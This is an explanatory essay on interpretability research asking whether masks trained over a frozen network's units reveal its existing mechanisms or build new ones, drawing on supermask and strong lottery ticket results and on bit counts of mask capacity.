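# Whether learned masks discover existing mechanisms or construct new ones

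## What a learned mask is, and what it means to find or to build a mechanism

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets from examples. Training produces a working network but no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find such an explanation by studying the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on a given input. Researchers usually begin by looking for the parts of the network that matter to a particular behaviour, such as a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) choosing between "he" and "she". A small set of parts offered as the explanation of a behaviour is called a circuit.

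One popular way to look for a circuit is to train a mask. The researcher keeps a trained network's weights fixed and attaches an on/off switch to each part. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks by repeatedly adjusting numbers to lower an error score, then looks for a setting that turns most switches off but preserves the behaviour. The parts left on are not necessarily where the full network produces the behaviour. Switching off most of a network is a drastic change, and the small network that remains may produce the behaviour in a way the full one never did.

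### Training the switches

A unit is whatever one switch in the mask controls. The intact model is the network before any masking, and the masked network is the same network running with only the kept units active. Fifty units already allow about 10^15 different masks, which is too many to try. Gradient descent cannot train 0-or-1 switches directly either, because a tiny change to a switch either does nothing or flips it, so there is no slope to follow. The usual solution is to let the switches take values between 0 and 1 during training, then convert them to 0 or 1 at the end.

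Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this to look for grammatical abilities in the language model BERT. Each unit *i* gets one trainable number, θ_i, and each training step draws a random gate Z_i from what is known as the hard concrete distribution:

$$U_i = \text{a random number between 0 and 1, all equally likely}$$

$$S_i = \sigma\big(\,[\,\theta_i + \ln U_i - \ln(1-U_i)\,]\,/\,\beta\,\big)$$

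$$Z_i = \operatorname{clip}\big(1.2\,S_i - 0.1\big)$$

The function σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the draws concentrate near the two ends. S_i never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the last line stretches its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips the result to between 0 and 1. A substantial share of the draws therefore lands on exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β = 0.66 and θ_i = 0, the gate is fully shut in about 17% of draws, fully open in another 17%, and partly open in the rest. With θ_i = 4, it is fully open in about 92%. When a draw isn't clipped, a small change in θ_i makes a small change in Z_i, which gives gradient descent the slope it needs.

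The masked network multiplies each unit by its gate, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_U\, L\big(f(x;\phi * Z),\,y\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{i}\sigma\big(\theta_i+\beta\ln 11\big)$$

where φ are the frozen weights and D is a set of examples of the task. The first term is the error of the masked network. The second is the average, over all d gates, of the probability that a gate is anything other than shut, and λ sets the price per unit. (A gate is shut when S_i is 1/12 or less, which is where the 11 comes from.) Cao and colleagues keep λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then hold it. They also train a small classifier on top of BERT together with the mask, so in their set-up not quite everything new is a switch.

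Researchers disagree about what the first term should reward. Cao and colleagues reward the correct answer, while Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, reward the answer that the intact model would have picked. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, match the intact model's whole output distribution using the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), and add a term that rewards scoring the right answer above a distractor.

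Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, learn masks without random gates. They set each switch with a hard step function on the forward pass and use the slope of a smooth curve, a "surrogate gradient", on the backward pass.

After training, the researcher rounds every gate to 0 or 1. Haider and colleagues keep a unit if θ_i exceeds −β ln 11, about −1.58 at their settings, because above that value the gate is more likely to be nonzero than zero. Rounding can hurt performance, since the soft mask that did well in training is not the hard mask that the researcher runs. For this reason, *SafeSeek* (2026), which trains masks over weights, neurons, attention heads and whole layers to locate safety behaviour in language models, rounds during training and uses a surrogate gradient for the rounding step. Gao and colleagues search again after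 training for the number of units that just meets a target error, and they report that this number is sometimes far from the one reached during training.

### What a switch controls, and what "off" means

Masks on the same network can differ greatly in how finely they divide its weights. Cao and colleagues group BERT's weights into blocks and give each block one switch. Their coarsest mask has 72 switches, each controlling a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, and their finest has about 42 million, one for each weight. Between these is a mask with one switch for each column of 768 weights, which corresponds to a neuron. Haider and colleagues point out that a neuron stays active until the mask has cut every one of its incoming weights, so a fine mask can remove many of a neuron's weights without removing the neuron.

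In transformer language models, a common unit to mask is the edge. Each component (an attention head, which moves information between words, or an MLP block, which transforms the information at a single word) adds its output to a running sum, and every later component takes that sum as input. An edge is one component's contribution to the input of one later component. Cutting an edge removes the contribution from that input but not from the inputs of other components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has roughly 32,500 edges.

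Switching a unit off, or ablating it, requires replacing its value with another. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on the prompt "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", averages 4 over many prompts, and has the value 1 when the year in the prompt is 1901 instead. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, and mean ablation sets it to 4. The third option is to use the neuron's value on another input, here 1. This is called resample ablation when the other input is drawn at random, and counterfactual ablation when it is a matched variant, like the 1901 prompt. Haider and colleagues use counterfactual ablation.

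None of these only removes information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of ablation. It deletes what the unit carried about the input, and the replacement value may also "spoof" the later layers, either by making one input look like another or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, in which the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They looked for the constant that did the least harm when it replaced a component. For the median head or MLP block, that constant did only 11.1% of the harm that zero did, so most of the damage from zeroing came from the zero itself and not from the missing information. Yu and colleagues nonetheless defend zero, because values from another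 run can retain traces of the input. Haider and colleagues reject both zero and the mean because they worry that the pruning "might simply learn a new solution".

A mask can also select the units to disturb instead of the units to keep. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) describes training a mask to select components such that overwriting their activations changes the model's answer in a specified way. The size penalty keeps the number of overwritten components small, so most of the model runs as usual. In the more common design, the penalty limits the number of components kept, so the search ends with almost the whole network ablated.

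### Two hypotheses about the units that remain

Suppose a masked network with thirty units gets 95% of the answers right. There are two things that may have happened.

The mask discovers a mechanism if the units it keeps already perform the same computation in the intact model as in the masked network. It constructs one if removing the other units creates a computation that the intact model does not use for the behaviour.

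Both definitions refer to the same thirty units with the same weights, and they differ only over what those units do when the rest of the network is running. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues described an early form of the worry, for masks over a model's input, and called it hindsight bias. Even if removing a word doesn't change the prediction, the model may still have been using that word.

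A toy model makes construction concrete. It must choose "she" or "he" for a name. Let g be +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, and let the output be a single score, positive for "she". The model has three units. Unit C writes 2g to the score. Unit A also writes 2g. Unit B comes after A, reads what A wrote and writes its negative. Under zero ablation the scores are:

| Active units | Female name | Male name |
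|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (intact model) | 2 − 2 + 2 = +2 | −2 + 2 − 2 = −2 |
| C only | +2 | −2 |
| A only | +2 | −2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the intact model, A has no effect on the answer. Activation patching shows this. If we run the model on a female name and overwrite A with its value from a male name, B cancels the new value just as it cancelled the old one, and the score stays at +2. Doing the same to C lowers the score to −2. Yet in the network that keeps only A, A alone determines the answer, and it does so only because B was deleted. The mask that keeps C therefore discovers an existing mechanism, while the mask that keeps A constructs a new one. The two masks are the same size and produce the same outputs, so both terms of the loss are equal for them, and which one training finds depends on chance factors such as the random draws of U.

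With a stronger cancelling pair, the loss does favour one circuit. Let A write 4g, which B again cancels. The intact model still scores 2g, but A alone now scores 4g. Under the usual logarithmic loss, C alone has a loss of about 0.127 per example and A alone about 0.018. A search that rewards correct answers will prefer A alone, the constructed circuit, because it is more confident than the model it is meant to explain. A search that rewards the intact model's preferred answer, as Yu and colleagues do, will prefer it for the same reason. Matching the intact model's full output distribution would favour C. If C did not exist, the intact model would score 0 on every name and be unable to do the task, but A alone would still get every name right.

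Real networks are messier than the toy model, but their components do change roles under ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Wang and colleagues had earlier found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally do the job. Neither finding involves cancellation, but in both cases, as in the toy model, a unit's role in the damaged network is poor evidence of its role in the healthy one.

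### When the mask does some of each

The best-documented case falls between the two definitions. Gao and colleagues train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, then train masks to extract very small circuits from them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the procedure on small two-layer models, using zero ablation instead of mean ablation. One task was to complete prompts like "when mia was at the park," with the right pronoun.

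The circuit runs through a single attention head. An attention head uses its query and key units to compute a weight for every earlier word, then passes on a weighted average of its value units' outputs for those words. In the intact model, this head puts most of its weight on the name. The mask removed all the query and key units, so in the masked network the head weights every word equally. The network still produces the right pronoun because the surviving value units respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average still carries the name's gender.

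The model learned those name detectors in training, and the mask found them. But the masked network carries their signal to the end of the sentence in a new way, and a reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name. A circuit can contain even less of what the model learned. In a circuit for telling questions from statements, Drori found a unit that acts as a question detector in the masked network, but in the intact model its value at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence was a question.

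So "discover" and "construct" are better thought of as answers about particular units and connections than as a verdict on a whole mask.

### What a high score leaves open

A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the rival hypothesis makes the result less likely. A high score for the masked network is therefore weak evidence that the mask discovered an existing mechanism. The search selects units for doing the task, so the kept units should do it whether the mask discovered the mechanism or constructed it. Mask training is also an established way to teach networks new things. Cao and colleagues cite work in which a mask adapted an image classifier to tasks it had not been trained on, and masks can make even random, untrained networks perform tasks. Finding a small circuit is no stronger evidence, because the search also selects for smallness.

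In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show that very different masks can score equally well. On the indirect object task, they trained one edge mask for GPT-2, then a second with an added penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both got 100% of the answers right. They had 96 edges in common, about the overlap expected by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many such mechanisms side by side in normal operation. That may be so, but the perfect scores come from runs in which every edge the mask removed contributed zero, and two circuits constructed by the training would have scored just as well.

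One further number gives some reason for doubt. With the first mask's edges cut and everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly a coin flip, even though 1,193 of the second mask's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is silent. (The search explicitly trained for that collapse, which makes it harder to interpret.)

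Which hypothesis holds matters because people want to use circuits to predict what the intact model will do on inputs nobody has tried. This sometimes works. In one of their sparse models, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If the model does this, a long enough list should dilute the average and lead to the wrong closing bracket. They tested the unmasked model on long lists, and it made that mistake.

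Drori's pronoun experiments show the opposite outcome. The prompts had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and in every training prompt the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender, or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The search often returned a circuit that uses the second name. When both names have the same gender, that circuit gives almost no probability to the right pronoun, while the intact model gets 81% of those prompts right.

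## Why choosing weights can be enough to make an untrained network work

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers and its answers are no better than guesses, so it contains no mechanism for a mask to discover. Researchers have trained masks that make such networks recognise images and translate sentences, with every weight left at its random starting value. These masks, called supermasks, are the clearest case of construction, because the ability did not exist until the mask removed some of the weights.

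Removing weights can give a neuron an ability it didn't have. For example, a neuron might take a 28 by 28 picture of a handwritten digit and add up the 784 pixels, each multiplied by a random weight between −1 and 1. At first, it responds to no particular shape. Deleting the negative weights on the pixels in a central vertical strip, and the positive weights on the pixels to either side, makes it detect something like a "1", because ink inside the strip now raises the total and ink outside lowers it. The remaining weights keep their random values, so the information about what a "1" looks like comes entirely from the choice of which weights to delete.

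### From lottery tickets to supermasks

Supermasks came out of research on whether a small network can learn as well as a large one. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to their original random values, and trained the smaller network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the smaller network fell behind the full one only when about 3% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin gave the surviving weights new random values instead, accuracy already dropped when about 21% remained. They called the surviving subnetwork, with its original starting values, a "winning ticket".

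In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) investigated why this procedure works. The procedure holds deleted weights at zero. When they instead froze these weights at their initial random values, the networks did worse at most levels of pruning. They suspected that training had already been pushing most of the deleted weights towards zero, so setting them to zero did part of what training would do. To check, they zeroed only the deleted weights that had moved towards zero during training and froze the rest at their initial values. This did as well as the original procedure when they deleted few weights, and better when they deleted many. Zeroing the same number of deleted weights at random did worse, and zeroing the ones that had moved away from zero did worse still.

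If masking is a kind of training, a mask should improve a network that has had no other training. Zhou and colleagues trained a network, made a mask that kept the weights that ended up largest, and applied it to the network's initial random weights. Accuracy on MNIST rose from the 10% expected by chance to nearly 40%. A stricter rule, which also required a weight to have kept its sign during training, gave 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Replacing each random weight with a constant of the same sign raised these accuracies to 86% and 41%.

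These simple masks still depend on training, because each is made by comparing a network's initial weights with its trained ones. The mask therefore carries information about the task from the trained copy to the untrained one. In their last experiment, Zhou and colleagues learned masks without a trained copy. They froze a network at its random weights and gave each weight one trainable number, which a sigmoid turned into a probability. On every training step, each weight was randomly switched on with that probability. The best learned masks reached 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Most masks did better still when each training step multiplied a layer's weights by the ratio of its total weights to those switched on, which keeps the signal from fading.

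| Network | Simple mask, random weights | Simple mask, constants | Learned mask, random weights | Learned mask, constants, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.3% | 86.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3% | 37.4% | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7% | 39.7% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0% | 41.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

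The mask figures are for the pruning level that scored best on the test images, so they are slightly inflated. Even so, on the six-layer network, a mask over untrained weights scored within two points of ordinary training.

### Edge-popup, step by step

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, thought that randomly sampling masks limited the performance of Zhou's method. With millions of weights, random sampling will almost never produce the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradient noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, instead picks the mask by a fixed rule at every step. An "edge" here is a single weight connecting two neurons, whereas in transformer circuits the term means a larger connection between components.

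1. Draw all the weights at random and freeze them. Give the weight $w_{uv}$, which connects neuron u to neuron v, a trainable score $s_{uv}$.
2. On the forward pass, keep the k% of weights in each layer with the highest scores, and treat the rest as zero. Neuron v then receives the input

$$I_v=\sum_u w_{uv}\,Z_u\,h(s_{uv})$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of neuron u, and h is 1 for a score in the top k% and 0 otherwise.

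3. On the backward pass, treat h as if it passed the score through unchanged. This kind of surrogate gradient is called the straight-through estimator.
4. Update every score, including those of the weights currently switched off, with learning rate α:

$$s_{uv}\leftarrow s_{uv}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

Suppose a layer has only four edges, all leading into neuron v, and k is 50. The learning rate is 0.1, and the slope of the loss with respect to v's input is −1, so raising that input would lower the loss.

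| Edge | $w_{uv}Z_u$ | Score before | Score after | Kept before | Kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| B | −0.3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | yes | no |
| C | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | no | yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | no | no |

Edge C "pops up" and replaces B, which raises the input to v from −0.1 to 0.6, the direction that lowers the loss. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap like this always lowers the loss on the current batch of examples if the loss is smooth and the input to v changes only a little.

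In ordinary training, the gradient for a weight is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}Z_u$. In step 4, edge-popup multiplies this gradient by the frozen weight and uses the result to update the weight's score. The search therefore uses much the same learning signal as ordinary training, except that it can change the network only by turning weights on or off.

Accuracy was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. It was worst when the mask kept almost none or almost all of them, since keeping every weight leaves the random network unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a mask that kept half of the random weights in a wide enough six-layer network did as well as training the whole network normally. Even when Ramanujan and colleagues held the number of kept weights fixed, starting from a wider network gave better accuracy, because there were more weights to choose from.

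The largest test used ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes. A random Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, reached 73.3% accuracy with a mask that kept 20.6 million of them. This matches a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, but falls short of the 78.1% that a trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches. The result also depended on how the random weights were chosen. Within each layer, they all had the same size and differed only in sign. When the weights instead came from a normal distribution, accuracy fell to 67.95%.

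### The strong hypothesis and the original one

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that any sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that performs competitively without training. This is now called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. In Frankle and Carbin's original lottery ticket hypothesis, the kept weights are still trained, so the mask only selects a good starting point for gradient descent. Larger networks, including transformers, depend even more on training. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reviews work that found winning tickets in these networks by resetting the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

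Only the strong version of the lottery ticket hypothesis is evidence that a mask can build an ability by itself. A winning ticket in the original sense may be useless until it is trained, so its existence does not cast doubt on circuits found with masks, which must work as soon as the mask is applied to frozen weights.

### Why a good subnetwork should exist

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved the conjecture in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For any target network with *l* layers and weights of bounded size, a wide enough random network with 2*l* layers will, with high probability, have a mask that brings its output within ε of the target's on every input of length at most 1. The required width grows polynomially with the size of the target, the input dimension and 1/ε. The mask keeps about as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor.

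The layers are doubled because a mask on a single random matrix can only keep each entry or set it to zero, which is rarely enough to imitate a given matrix. Two random layers in a row offer many routes from each input to each output, one through every neuron in between. Each route multiplies the signal by its own random number, and the mask determines which routes stay open. Most networks also apply a ReLU at each neuron, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Malach and colleagues handle this by using one route for positive signals and another for negative ones, since $wx=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-wx)$.

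The proof requires a single route to match each target weight on its own. The chance that a random route lands within ε of a target is roughly proportional to ε, so the random network needs on the order of 1/ε routes per target weight. For an error of 0.01, it needs hundreds of routes per weight.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, noticed that a mask does not have to settle for one route. It can leave several open, and their numbers add up. Suppose the target weight is 0.5 and five routes carry the random numbers −0.8, 0.31, 0.74, −0.26 and 0.17. The closest single number is 0.31, which is off by 0.19. But

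$$0.31+0.17=0.48\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.74-0.26=0.48$$

so two different subsets come within 0.02 of the target. They have no number in common. The two masks would produce identical outputs from entirely separate parts of the network.

The same five numbers can imitate other targets as well:

| Target weight | Routes left open | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31, 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.74, −0.26 | 0.48 |
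| 0.1 | −0.8, 0.74, 0.17 | 0.11 |
| −0.5 | −0.8, 0.31 | −0.49 |

Five numbers have 32 subsets, whose sums can come within 0.085 of every target between −0.5 and 0.5. Each additional number doubles the count of subsets, so the gaps between the sums shrink by about half. This is why the number of routes needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Lueker proved the exact statement for random numbers in 1998, and Pensia and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks. Their random network has twice as many layers as the target, as in Malach's theorem, but its width needs to increase only by a factor logarithmic in the target's size and 1/ε. For two-layer networks, they show that no construction can do much better.

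They also tested this on a trained two-layer digit classifier with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. They replaced each weight with a subset of about 21 random numbers that approximated it, and accuracy did not change. An exact solver took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores to choose the subsets.

According to the theorem, a random network of the required size contains, with high probability, good imitations of all target networks of the given shape at once. One subnetwork labels a photograph of a cat "cat", and another labels the same photograph "truck". For interpretability, this means that finding the cat-labelling subnetwork gives us no information about the random network, because the search would have found the truck-labelling one if the researcher had asked for it.

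Proving that a good subnetwork exists does not guarantee that a search will find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible dataset. Pensia's solver was given the target weights, which a mask search does not have. The concern that learned masks construct new mechanisms therefore rests on both the theorems, which explain why good subnetworks are plentiful, and the experiments, which show that gradient descent finds good ones on real images.

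### Switching off whole neurons is much weaker

In all of these results, the mask can switch individual weights on or off. Malach and colleagues also study a two-layer random network in which the mask can only keep or remove whole hidden neurons. They prove that selecting neurons this way is equivalent, up to a polynomial increase in width, to a much older method called random features. In that method, the hidden neurons stay random, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs into an answer.

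A weight mask could turn the noisy digit neuron from earlier into a "1" detector. A neuron mask can only keep or discard that neuron and cannot change which pixels it responds to. To get a "1" detector, the mask would have to select many noisy neurons whose sum happens to behave like one, which is unlikely to work in high dimensions. Earlier work showed that random features cannot approximate even one ReLU neuron unless the number of features, or the size of the weights that combine them, is exponential in the input dimension. Neuron masks on random two-layer networks are equivalent to random features, so they have the same limit, while weight masks can imitate a ReLU neuron efficiently.

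Despite this limit, a neuron mask on a wide enough random network can still solve the many easier problems that random features can solve. The theorem also does not cover deeper networks. A later paper, *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (da Cunha and d'Amore, 2023), gives a positive result for image networks under structured pruning, which removes weights in groups instead of one at a time.

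The advantage of fine masks also appears in trained networks. *MASKerade* (2026) describes how to turn one language model into several specialised ones by learning masks over its weights. On both models tested, weight-level masks outscored neuron-level masks on all five benchmarks.

### Masks on random transformers

Most circuit research today is about transformers, so it matters whether these results hold for them. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applies the edge-popup method to machine translation, measuring quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. On a small German–English task, a fully random transformer with half of its weights masked reached 29.45, against 34.66 for a trained one. On a larger English–German task the gap was wider, at 17.29 against 27.51. Doubling the width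 and using embeddings (the vectors that represent words) from a trained model closed most of both gaps, raising the scores to 34.14 and 25.24. The mask alone doesn't account for these higher scores, because the embeddings had already learned a good deal about the words.

Shen and colleagues reused a single random layer at every depth, instead of giving each layer its own random weights, and trained a different mask for each use. This made no significant difference to the score on the smaller task. In such a network, every difference between what the early and late layers do comes from the masks.

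The theory took longer to reach transformers, because attention multiplies two transformed inputs together, which the older proofs did not cover. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, found a way around this. The score that decides how much word *i* attends to word *j* is, leaving out a scaling factor,

$$x_i^{\top}\,W_Q\,W_K^{\top}\,x_j$$

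where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors for the two words and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The two matrices stand next to each other, so they act like two layers of a simple network. A mask on two random matrices can therefore imitate any single merged matrix, by the same subset-sum argument as before. The value and output matrices also stand next to each other, and the same argument covers them.

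A random attention layer with H heads and input dimension d contains a subnetwork that approximates any attention layer with the same number of heads and input dimension to within an error ε, if its hidden dimension is on the order of $d\log(Hd^{3/2}/\varepsilon)$. The error does not grow with the length of the text. Otsuka and colleagues extend the proof to whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, which practical models have. In a small synthetic test, the error fell as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$ in the hidden dimension n, so about 12 extra dimensions halved it. They also ran edge-popup on random GPT-2 models of three sizes. Multiplying the query and key weights by about 2.8, as their proof suggests, brought the loss closer to that of trained models.

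Researchers often use attention patterns to interpret a head, but a weight mask can give a head with random weights almost any attention pattern. If a masked head attends to the name in a sentence, researchers can't conclude from the pattern alone that training produced it.

The searches in these transformer experiments used edge-popup, which most circuit searches do not. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, use a method closer to that of circuit researchers. Apart from the Gaussian noise in the gates, it is the method Cao and colleagues used to look for grammar in BERT, including the penalty on open gates.

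A mask search with a size penalty also works on random networks, and it keeps far fewer weights than edge-popup. On CIFAR-10, a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy with 90.5% of its weights removed, while edge-popup had to keep half of the weights to match that. A random vision transformer reached 76% with 90% removed, and a random Swin-T reached 80% with half removed, against 87.26% for a trained one. Tsayag and Lindenbaum describe these as the first strong lottery tickets in transformers, which overlooks the translation results of 2021. Their results show that a size penalty does not prevent construction, so a sparse network that works may still have been built by the search.

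### How far this carries over to circuit searches

Supermasks show that a mask search can produce a working network where there was no existing mechanism to discover. This does not show that a typical circuit search does the same, because the two kinds of search differ in ways that make it easier for a supermask search to construct a working network.

The biggest difference is what each switch controls. The random Wide ResNet-50 had 69 million switches, and even the sparsest masks on a network of that kind keep more than six million weights. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads or roughly 32,500 edges to switch, and Chen and colleagues' first mask for the indirect object task kept under 4% of the edges. Switching a head on or off leaves its weights unchanged, so a head mask can't make a new detector out of them as a weight mask can. It can still change what the head receives by removing earlier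 heads. The theorems above do not cover masks that switch whole heads or edges, and results on other coarse units are mixed. Neuron masks on random two-layer networks are much weaker than weight masks, but da Cunha and d'Amore show that a large enough random image network contains good subnetworks even when the mask removes weights in groups.

However, a trained network's neurons already respond to useful features of the text, so selecting among them is a better starting point than selecting among random ones. Malach's equivalence suggests, though only by analogy, that a neuron mask on a trained layer might do some of what a new classifier trained on that layer could do. The proof relies on a large supply of independent random neurons, which a trained layer does not provide. But construction in trained networks does not need millions of switches. The question detector that Drori found in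 a masked sparse model was a single unit. The tasks are also much smaller, as choosing between "he" and "she" demands far less of a mask than sorting photographs into a thousand classes.

For some searches the supermask results apply more directly. Cao and colleagues' finest mask on BERT switched individual weights, and *SafeSeek* can too. Other designs are in between. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026), the mask covers only the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, so switching everything off restores the earlier model instead of disabling it. The mask has one gate for each row and column of each matrix. A 768 by 768 matrix therefore has 1,536 gates, while a weight mask would have 589,824. None of the theorems above covers this kind of mask.

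## Counting how much a mask can encode

The supermask theorems are about random networks, mostly with one switch per weight, and most circuit searches have neither feature. A cruder argument applies to every kind of mask. If a search changes only the switches, everything it learns from its examples must be stored in their settings, so the number of possible settings puts an upper limit on how much it can learn.

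### Bits in a mask

A mask over n units has 2^n possible settings. Picking one of them takes n yes/no answers, or n bits. If the search must keep exactly k units, fewer settings are available, and the limit drops to

$$b=\log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

where the bracket, read "n choose k", is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. A mask that keeps 30 units of 1,000 can carry at most about 191 bits, which is between six and seven per kept unit. Doubling the pool to 2,000 units raises the limit to about 221 bits, or one extra bit for each kept unit.

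This count assumes that the researcher fixed k beforehand. If the search chose k, stating it takes up to 10 more bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a general method that adds 2 log₂ b bits for the length of the description, about 15 here. Neither addition changes the count much.

For large masks, a good estimate is n times H(k/n), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It puts masks from the earlier sections on one scale:

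| Mask | Switches | Kept | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 30 | 191 |
| First GPT-2 edge mask of Chen and colleagues | about 32,500 | 1,158 | about 7,200 |
| BERT, one switch per neuron | 55,296 | any number | 55,296 |
| Random Wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 69 million | 20.6 million | about 61 million |

The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, each labelled with one of a thousand classes. A label takes about 10 bits, so all the labels together take about 13 million bits. The last mask can encode more than four times that many. It did well on photographs outside the training set, so it did more than memorise, but its capacity did not guarantee that.

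The count is an upper bound on how much a mask can encode about the data. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, treat a learned mask as a set of binary parameters and measure its contribution by the mutual information between mask and data, which is the number of bits by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about the mask. This can be far below the upper bound, because chance determines some of the mask's values. In the toy pronoun model, unit A alone and unit C alone scored equally well, so the choice between them carried no information about the task.

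Their argument also implies that a search can learn even if it only selects among existing subnetworks. A researcher who tests every subnetwork on the data and keeps the best one has put information about the data into the mask, as gradient descent would.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how much noise pruned networks could memorise. They compared networks with equal numbers of surviving weights and trained those weights on noisy data, including random points with coin-flip labels. Networks whose masks came from first training the full network memorised more than networks whose masks came before any training. The researchers attribute the gap to information in the mask. This explanation is plausible, but they could compute that information only in a tiny network, and the surviving weights were also being trained in the memorisation experiments.

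### 72 bits of BERT

Bit counts first entered this literature as a way to compare probes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether they contain some property, such as a word's part of speech. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that a probe's accuracy means little without its complexity, since a complex enough probe can learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues applied this to masks on BERT. They charged one bit per switch and varied how many weights each switch controls:

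| One switch controls | Bits |
|---|---|
| a whole matrix, 768 × 768 | 72 |
| 768 × 192 weights | 288 |
| 768 × 24 weights | 2,304 |
| 768 × 6 weights | 9,216 |
| one neuron, 768 weights | 55,296 |
| 192 weights | 221,184 |
| 24 weights | 1,769,472 |
| 6 weights | 7,077,888 |
| a single weight | 42,467,328 |

(Cao and colleagues count 72 matrices of 768 by 768. BERT has six large matrices in each of its 12 layers, which does make 72, but two of the six are four times larger than that. The finest mask may really have about 85 million switches, which only strengthens the contrast.)

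They compared the mask to a probe with one hidden layer on top of BERT. The probe has two matrices of 768 by r numbers, and they varied its complexity by changing the rank r from 1 to 768. A real number doesn't take a fixed number of bits to encode, so they plotted the probe twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per number.

The masks were more accurate than the hidden-layer probe at every level of complexity. A 72-bit mask was enough for high accuracy in part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which). The probe's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. Cao and colleagues do not claim that 72 bits are enough for their third task, finding the names of people and places.

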